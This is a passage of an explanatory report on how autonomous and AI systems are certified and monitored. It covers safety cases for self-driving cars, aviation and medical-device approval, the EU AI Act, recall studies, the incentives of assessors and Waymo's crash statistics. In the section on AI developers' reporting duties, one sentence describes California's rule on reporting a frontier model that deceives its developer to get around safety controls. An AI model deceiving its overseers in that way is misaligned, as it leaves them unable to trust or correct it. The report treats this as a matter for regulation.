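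Work on the next version has already begun. The drafting group's timetable, in GlobalAutoRegs, includes at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the requirements for safety cases and in-service monitoring as subjects for further work. In October 2026, Japan also proposed a review of what the rules should require of end-to-end systems, because it was concerned that investigators might be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the root cause of an accident. Companies were using end-to-end designs well before the vote, so even rules without fixed tests can fall behind the technology.

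### Performance rules or process rules?

Carmakers and consumer advocates both think the "competent and careful" driver standard is too vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls a measurable human benchmark an active area of research and warns against putting it into law too early. Consumer Reports accepts the comparison as a general idea but wants objective criteria, so that manufacturers can certify compliance and NHTSA can check it.

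The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, read the same draft more favourably, supporting its focus on performance-based requirements (AAMVA, 2026). The readings differ partly because of the word "performance". The draft states results that the car should achieve, such as not causing collisions, but gives no measurement for deciding whether it has achieved them.

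The Alliance's stronger objection is that process rules set no minimum level of performance. It wants objective, scenario-based metrics that manufacturers can meet however they choose. It still supported adopting GTR 26.

It is right about process rules, but its alternative has the problems that make a general pass mark hard to write. Somebody would have to choose the scenarios, and the car's record in them would not show how it handles others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) acknowledges that a trustworthy safety case needs acceptance criteria but leaves open how to set them. It mentions one way to define competent driving, in which expert assessors observe human drivers and record their opinions of them. That would give regulators a benchmark, but it would depend on the assessors' opinions.

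China plans to use both kinds of rule. Its draft national standard covers the core technical content of GTR 26 and adds a uniform set of test scenarios, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). This seems the better approach, because fixed tests can set a minimum for situations engineers understand well, such as the cut-in, and the safety case can deal with the rest. The danger is that manufacturers and authorities come to treat passing the fixed tests as sufficient.

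### How to build a safety case

Britain's nuclear and offshore industries used safety cases long before anyone wrote them for cars. An explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation present a safety case to the regulator.

A safety case starts with a *claim*, a statement that somebody could show to be false. The *evidence* is the test results, calculations and records that support the claim, and the *argument* explains why they support it. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt any of these. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

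A fragment for a car with a monitor that watches its perception network might look like this. The test results are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If low sun blinds the camera, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, even on a wet road. |
| Argument | The car drives at no more than 30 km/h into low sun. The monitor notices within half a second that the network has lost the pedestrian, and the fallback then has room to stop. |
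| Evidence: calculation | The car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes take full effect and 8.7 metres while braking, or about 16 metres in total. |
| Evidence: test | The monitor reacted in time in all 300 simulated runs with glare. |
| Defeater | In every run, the network was already tracking the pedestrian when the glare began. If someone steps out during the glare, the monitor has no track to lose. |
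| Response | Limit the claim to pedestrians the car was already tracking. Make a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the radar checker detects the others. |

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a miss support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for runs like those in the test. The defeater doesn't change that figure, but it shows that the claim covered people the test left out. After the response, the case contains an unsupported claim about radar, so a reader can see that the work isn't finished.

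Other defeaters remain. The simulated glare may differ from real glare, or the car may not recognise that it is driving into low sun and so not slow down. At 50 km/h on the same wet road, it would need about 37 metres to stop. The team can answer such doubts with more evidence, change the design, or record the doubts as accepted. The last option is legitimate if the risk is small and someone with the authority to accept it has done so openly.

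*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends developing the safety argument alongside the requirements. If the engineers in the example had written the claim first, they could have included pedestrians who step out during the glare before doing 300 runs without them.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the best-known standard for the safety case of a self-driving car. It consists largely of prompts, topics that the safety case has to address, including the operational design domain, perception, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle. A team working through a prompt about kinds of pedestrian, for example, might notice that it has no pictures of people in wheelchairs. Some prompts are mandatory, but developers can set others aside if they explain why the topic does not apply or why they have dealt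 with it differently.

The prompts pass on experience. When an accident reveals a new hazard, the editors can add it to the prompts, and later developers have to consider it. The list of failure modes grows but remains incomplete, so UL 4600 also calls for developers to monitor their vehicles and update the safety case when something unexpected happens.

An assessor checks whether the safety case meets UL 4600. The assessor must be independent of the development team but may work for the same company. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, driving test or level of acceptable risk, and it does not require a certificate from an outside body. A company that follows it has a safety case and an assessor's findings. Anyone who wants to know how safe the car is has to read both, but companies rarely publish either in full.

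AMLAS, short for *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, deals with the part that older standards handle worst. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. It divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages:

1. Set out what the component does and how it could contribute to a hazard.
2. Turn the safety requirements on the vehicle into requirements on the component.
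3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use in training.
6. Integrate the model into the vehicle and test it there.

Each stage comes with a template for an argument. In the second stage, for example, a requirement that the car detect people near a crossing becomes a requirement on how accurately the network must locate them in each picture, and in what light. Someone then has to argue that a network that meets this new requirement will enable the car to meet the original one.

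In 2023, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Their system brakes for pedestrians, but it runs only in a simulator, on a simple road in good conditions. The case shows that engineers can carry out all six AMLAS stages, though a car on public roads would need far more evidence at each stage.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby began to set out in 2020, is a stricter way of arguing that a system is safe. In many safety cases, the narrower claims only make the main claim more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to imply it, so the author has to state any missing step as a separate claim. In the fragment above, the author would have to add "every pedestrian is already being tracked when the glare begins", which a reader would immediately see is false.

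They also want developers to search for defeaters, record them, including the ones they have answered, and stop only when they can't think of any realistic new information that would change the conclusion. Evidence counts only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. The 300 runs would probably have exposed a monitor that missed one pedestrian in 100. But a monitor that missed one in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of passing all 300, so a pass does little to distinguish it from a perfect one.

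### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

*The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the safety case as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly, and the ministry's team did not properly supervise it. All three assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades. The safety case became paperwork to confirm that assumption, and it missed how serious the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was.

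Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and more closely involving the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for risks.

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest (confirmation bias). She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis, and that regulators shouldn't rely on an argument written by the company seeking approval.

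Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this by requiring teams to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt their argument. That helps, but a team can list only weak doubts that are easy to answer. A separate group assigned to break the argument would be better protection if it has time, access to the data and nothing to gain from approval. Even then, reviewers with the same training as the developers may overlook the same things, much as separately written programs can contain the same mistakes.

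### Is there evidence that safety cases prevent accidents?

Leveson also complained that nobody had properly tested whether safety cases work, and there is still little evidence. Their effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and safety cases are usually introduced alongside other changes. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and operators changed their equipment and procedures, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes.

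Supporters can fairly reply that the alternatives have not been properly tested either. Leveson has praised SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that demands objective evidence for each part of a submarine that keeps water out. The navy started the programme after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, and has not lost a submarine certified under it since. That record is impressive, but it too is a before-and-after comparison within a single organisation, and submarine hulls change far more slowly than driving software.

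The argument for requiring safety cases therefore rests more on reasoning than on accident statistics. A company that writes one has to state what it believes and why, so other people can challenge it. This benefit disappears if nobody outside the company reads the document carefully. Consumer Reports fears that a safety case would then become a "documentation exercise", and it wants independent experts to check the claims. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that outside reviewers also have to use their judgement, so their review doesn't make the result objective. But an outside reviewer can still find a mistake that the company has missed or would prefer to ignore, and QinetiQ might have found one in the Nimrod safety case.

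An assessor also cannot calculate whether a safety case is good enough. Several researchers have proposed formulas that combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into a single number. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such proposals and found plausible examples in which each gave an unreasonable answer. Two competent assessors can therefore disagree about the same case, and there is no agreed method to settle which is right.

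Under Regulation No. 185, one such judgement can count in many countries, because they recognise one another's approvals. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to those that only receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest assessment.

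The guidance document should reduce these differences, and so should a series of workshops that began in October 2026, where authorities and manufacturers compare interpretations. But the wording of the guidance is also open to negotiation. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would change the description of the performance problems that manufacturers must report as an unreasonable risk. It would delete the references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall limits on exposure to hazards, and change "suggests" to "could suggest".

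## Who certifies, and do certified systems fail less?

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a new model without showing a safety case to anyone. Aircraft, medical devices and weapons face some outside or official review first, and the European Union is introducing a procedure for uses of AI that it considers high-risk.

| Setting | Who judges | Main evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | The manufacturer | Tests in the federal standards, none of which covers automated driving | Before sale, with the regulator able to step in later |
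| Aircraft | The aviation authority, with much of the work delegated to the manufacturer's staff | Failure analysis, development records, ground and flight tests | Before a design enters service, and again for significant changes |
| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Usually a comparison with a device already on the market | Before sale, and again for changes outside an agreed plan |
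| US weapons | The Department of Defense, which also buys and uses them | Developmental and operational tests, legal and policy reviews | Before development and before fielding |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Usually the company that provides the system, sometimes an outside body | Technical documentation and the company's quality system | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Cars in the United States

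A company can add sensors and driving software to an ordinary car without any federal assessment of how the software drives, although some states require a permit. The car's certificate still covers its brakes, lights and airbags. If the company removes the steering wheel and pedals, the car may no longer comply with standards that assume a human driver, in which case the company needs an exemption. Removing the controls can therefore lead to more federal review before sale than adding the driving software. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), many of the standards were written around the technology of the 1970s or 1980s.

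The regulator, NHTSA, has more power once cars are on the road. It can investigate a defect and order a recall even if the car meets every standard. Companies must also report certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025, and 787 involving driver assistance. Its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

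NHTSA also used to grant exemptions with conditions fixed for a vehicle's whole life, but it can now start by permitting a small operation and widen or narrow that permission as the software changes. This approach resembles the staged deployment that statisticians recommend, but it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. In July 2026, NHTSA gave Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox a two-year exemption for 2,500 vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

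In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. The law requires them to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must be able to check compliance themselves. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A rule that cars must drive like a "competent and careful" human, as in the new UN regulations, would not give manufacturers that certainty. NHTSA plans to identify the behaviours a car must perform and a test for each, and to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

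Until then, oversight before sale is mostly voluntary. NHTSA is rewriting its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, and possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases and behaviour after a crash. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme under which companies would have submitted to closer federal review. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory safety management systems in a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that a consortium's work is no substitute for binding rules.

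### Aircraft

Aviation authorities approve each new aircraft design before it enters service. For large aircraft, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, limit how often a failure may happen based on its severity.

| Worst effect of the failure | Example | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
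| Hazardous | Serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from rough arithmetic. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident per ten million flight hours. For convenience, and without counting, they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour.

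Engineers can calculate these probabilities for pumps and sensors but not for software. Machine learning also fits badly into the development process that DO-178C sets out. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service and need a different kind of assurance.

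EASA has gone further towards rules. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for AI that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more independent systems for later. The specifications centre on "learning assurance", in which developers justify the data, the training process and the claim that the model will work on inputs it has not seen. This replaces some of the tracing from requirements to code, but gives no way to show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours.

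The FAA authorises units within manufacturers, staffed by their own employees, to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Congress restricted this delegation in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA must now review the assumptions about how pilots will respond before it can delegate work on critical design features.

### Medical devices

In the United States, most AI-enabled medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This usually requires no clinical trial. The FDA demands more evidence for the riskiest devices and has a separate route for new types of device that pose less risk.

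Clearance normally covers one version of the software, which is awkward for products that developers want to retrain. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. The plan has three parts. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, they might contain the following:

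1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new make of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the test data and the lowest acceptable detection rate.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, such as the chance that performance on older scanners gets worse.

If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the old version stays in use. A change the plan does not cover may need a new application.

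This is one of the few working ways to deal with certificates going out of date when software changes, but it relies heavily on the test data. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries 20 such versions, each with an independent chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing them all on the same data would make those chances dependent but wouldn't remove the problem, so the plan needs to limit who can see the test data and how often they can reuse it.

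### Weapons

The defence ministry that buys and uses an autonomous weapon also decides whether it is ready. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic tests, including against an adversary trying to make the system fail. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some types are exempt, including certain weapons that defend ships or bases under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

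The department's 2024 manual on operational testing requires testers to consider the operators as well as the software, and to reevaluate the system as it changes. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, so a good result against last year's decoys may not hold against new ones.

Congress created an independent test office inside the Pentagon in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. For major programmes, the office approves the operational test plans and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked, but it cannot veto a purchase. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department said the office duplicated other work. That may be true of some tasks, but the cut came just as testers were being asked to test AI as well, and tests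 by the services that want the weapons would replace the office's.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers two groups of high-risk system. The first is AI put to uses listed in the law, such as screening job applicants or assessing loan applicants. The second is AI used as a safety component in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. The Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their existing approval systems.

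For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. Outside assessors, called *notified bodies* because governments notify the European Commission of their competence, are involved mainly in two cases. The first is AI in a regulated product, which goes through the assessment the product already needs, and this may include a notified body. The second is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. If they haven't, or if none exist, a notified body must assess the system.

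The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first finished standard, which covers the quality management system of companies that provide AI, appeared in October 2026. The others, including those on how accurate and robust AI systems should be, were still in development.

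Legislators responded by postponing the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the AI Act. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, late standards and late national assessment arrangements had made the burden heavier than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules for the listed uses were due to apply. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

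The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has gained time but hasn't fixed a law that demands too much. Others would draw the opposite conclusion from the delay, because it leaves people whose job applications these systems reject without the protection for another 16 months. The EU's procedure has no results to study yet.

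### What do recalls of medical AI show?

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens after approval, because the FDA publishes lists of both authorised devices and recalls. By July 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, according to TechTarget.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. But only about 3.4% of all the AI-enabled devices had a recall in their first year, and about 8% had one within five years.

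Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after allowing for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. For example, if 3% of validated devices had recalls, about 8% of the others would. Company type was even more strongly linked to recalls, with publicly traded companies making 53% of the devices but accounting for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Alternatively, large companies may find more faults because they have more devices in use and more people looking for problems.

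The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The study also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and many AI faults may be fixed through such updates.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by a second team (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a lower recall rate. Of the 903 devices it studied, all authorised by August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), and the median time to recall was 458 days. The recall data came from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. All three studies drew on the FDA's list, so they cover many of the same devices.

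| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference shrinks when the analysis adjusts for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study (range about 1% to 13%) and 4.9% without one (about 2% to 17%). For devices with missing information, the adjusted recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range is 0.84 to 3.52. The paper's abstract describes this as an increased likelihood of recall, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support.

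However, the adjustment may remove part of a real effect. The model adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after approval. If poor validation leads to wrong outputs that in turn lead to recalls, holding the reported problems constant hides some of the harm from poor validation. The model is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero. The true link probably lies between the raw and adjusted figures, but neither study shows that requiring a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

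Whether a device included hardware made more difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, which a test of the software alone would probably miss.

### Why certified products can look worse

The FDA had authorised every device in these studies, so the studies compare devices that had more evidence with devices that had less. They cannot show whether authorised devices fail less often than unauthorised ones would.

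Even with data on both certified and uncertified devices, simply comparing their failure rates would mislead if the riskier devices are the ones certified. Suppose risky devices fail 10% of the time without certification and 5% with it, while low-risk devices fail 1% of the time. If the law requires certification only for risky devices, certified devices will fail five times as often as uncertified ones (5% versus 1%), even though certification halved the failure rate of the risky devices.

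Ren and colleagues met a version of this problem when they compared recall rates for medical devices reviewed by the FDA and by accredited outside firms. The FDA lets these firms review some devices but keeps the riskier ones for itself. Before adjustment, the devices it kept had a recall rate of 4.1%, against 5.5% for the others. After adjustment, the devices it kept had the higher rate, though with a lot of uncertainty. Ren and colleagues think these devices may be more dangerous to begin with, so the higher rate doesn't show that FDA review makes devices worse.

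Voluntary certificates create the opposite bias, because careful companies are more likely to apply for them. Small aircraft show how hard it is to separate the effect of certification from other differences. In the United States, people can build and fly their own aircraft without the design approval that a factory model needs. In 2012 the NTSB reported that these home-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the country's general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. That gap is what one would expect if certification works, but the pilots and flights differed as well as the designs. Many of the accidents happened early in an aircraft's life, or to someone who had bought it second-hand and did not know it well.

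Other fields offer even less evidence. All airliners are certified, so there is no uncertified group to compare their excellent record with. American carmakers certify their own cars and European cars need type approval, but differences in roads, speeds and drinking would hide any effect on deaths. The United States has no federal certificate for automated driving, and weapons test results are often secret. No published study shows that certified autonomous systems fail less often than similar uncertified ones.

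A better study would compare similar products on either side of a legal threshold, or the same kind of product before and after a rule takes effect. The EU's two starting dates make such a study possible, because the rules will apply to the listed uses eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. To do it, researchers will need to start counting failures before December 2027.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

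Many AI companies already advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. Besides meeting the usual requirements of such a standard, a company must set an AI policy and assess how its systems affect people. The certification body samples documents and interviews staff.

The standard sets no limit on how often the company's products may fail, and the auditor doesn't have to measure how often they do. Suppose two companies sell software that detects pedestrians. One misses 1% of them, the other misses 10%, and each has decided that its rate is acceptable. If both recorded the risk, gave someone responsibility for it and reviewed the decision, both could hold a valid certificate. A buyer who wants to know the miss rate has to ask for test results.

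A company with good records may still notice a fault and trace the affected products more quickly. That is a reason to value the certificate, but no one has measured the effect for AI.

The difference matters because regulators may start to rely on management systems. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through an AI management system, citing ISO/IEC 42001 among other standards. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs, this would remove the need for AI test procedures for each product and for new approval of model updates. This approach would be easier to keep up to date than a list of tests, but the authority would still not know how often the AI fails.

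### Who pays the assessor?

Certification bodies and notified bodies usually charge the companies they assess, so a strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed this arrangement for about half of them. Auditors for this group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks of their readings. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the real figure was 59%. The new auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who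 pays. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than the safety of a neural network, so a lenient AI assessor would be harder to catch.

An honest assessor can also miss a great deal by checking only the management system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its files. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and audited it repeatedly, but the company hid the substitution. French inspectors discovered it in 2010, after several hundred thousand women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or examine devices unless they had evidence of a problem. EU law has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices.

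The case for letting manufacturers do some of the judging is still strong. Their engineers know the design better than any outside inspector, and a regulator that wanted to repeat their work would have to compete for the same scarce specialists. Repeating the work would also be slow. A company that updates its driving software every few weeks cannot wait months for each approval, and delay makes the system less safe if the update fixes a fault. Delegation works best where the regulator can check a sample of the work, choose that sample itself and withdraw the authority from anyone who gets it wrong. The regulator should also keep the few judgements on which the rest depend, such as how severe a failure would be.

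Even independent assessors lack agreed standards for judging the quality of their work, enough people with the right mix of skills, and good access to the systems they assess, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). An assessor who cannot see the training data or run tests on the model can only review the company's own account of it. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but specialist third-party firms were a relatively small part of that.

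These shortages make the incentive problem worse. If buyers cannot tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, they will choose the superficial one because it is cheaper. The roadmap set out plans to start with the assessors, through a consortium to draw up a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and an £11 million fund for new assessment methods.

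## What do failures in service show that tests did not?

Most assessors finish their work before the public has used a product much. Failures in service can show what the assessors missed, but only if somebody reports them. The American reporting rules for self-driving cars mainly cover crashes, so regulators often learn about other failures from videos and complaints.

### What companies must report about crashes

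NHTSA has required crash reports on automated cars since 2021. The current rules, in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They cover self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

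| Deadline | Crashes the company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after hearing of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or an airbag goes off. For self-driving cars, also any crash after which a vehicle needs towing. |
| The 15th of the following month | Self-driving cars only: other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. |

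The previous version set a one-day deadline and required a further report at ten days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

These rules cover most kinds of crash. A company must report a crash it has only read about in the news, even if it has not yet checked the story. It must also report a crash in which its car touched nothing but may have contributed, for example by braking suddenly and causing a lorry to swerve into a van. But the order does not require a report if nobody hits anything.

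The order doesn't ask for a fleet's total mileage either, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three items an outsider would most want when working out how the system failed: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened.

### Why disengagements are a poor measure

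California has also collected counts of disengagements (takeovers by the test driver), but the number per mile is a poor measure of how safe a car is.

Suppose two companies' cars each make 100 mistakes in 100,000 miles. Operators at the first company take over for 80 of them, and operators at the second for 20. The second company's record looks four times better, although its operators did not take over for the other 80 mistakes. A company can also improve its record by testing on easier roads.

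Takeover counts omit mistakes that the operator doesn't notice. They also omit mistakes in commercial driverless service, which has no test driver to take over, so the measure disappears as the public's exposure grows. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed replacing the counts with reports on particular events, such as system failures and cars that get stuck.

### What AI developers must report

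Rules for developers of the most capable AI models are newer and set a much higher threshold of harm for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as stolen model weights or a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

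New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for this, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

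Carmakers have to report $1,000 in damage, but most near misses with an AI model fall below the American reporting thresholds. The deception clause is an exception because it applies even when nobody is hurt. These laws may alert officials to a disaster, but they will probably produce too few reports to calculate a failure rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the longest record of driving without anyone behind the wheel. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crashes reported to NHTSA from its first 56.7 million such miles, up to January 2025, with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions,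 which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

The newest figures, from Waymo's safety website, cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
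| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human benchmark takes several steps to build:

1. Take police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars.
2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's cars with a count of human crashes would make them look almost twice as bad as they are.
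3. Give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so the weighting matters a lot.
4. For injury crashes, allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. This raises the human rate by almost half.

The last step is the easiest to question, but it changes little. Without it, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison doesn't include that correction and also shows a reduction of 82%.

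Chance doesn't explain the difference either. The published rates imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%. Serious crashes are much rarer, with about three for Waymo against an expected 58 for human drivers, so the range is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%. Both ranges account only for chance and assume the benchmark is right.

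The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Sober drivers in new cars would be a stricter benchmark, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo cites an insurance study, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compares its cars with newer ones but doesn't exclude drunk drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

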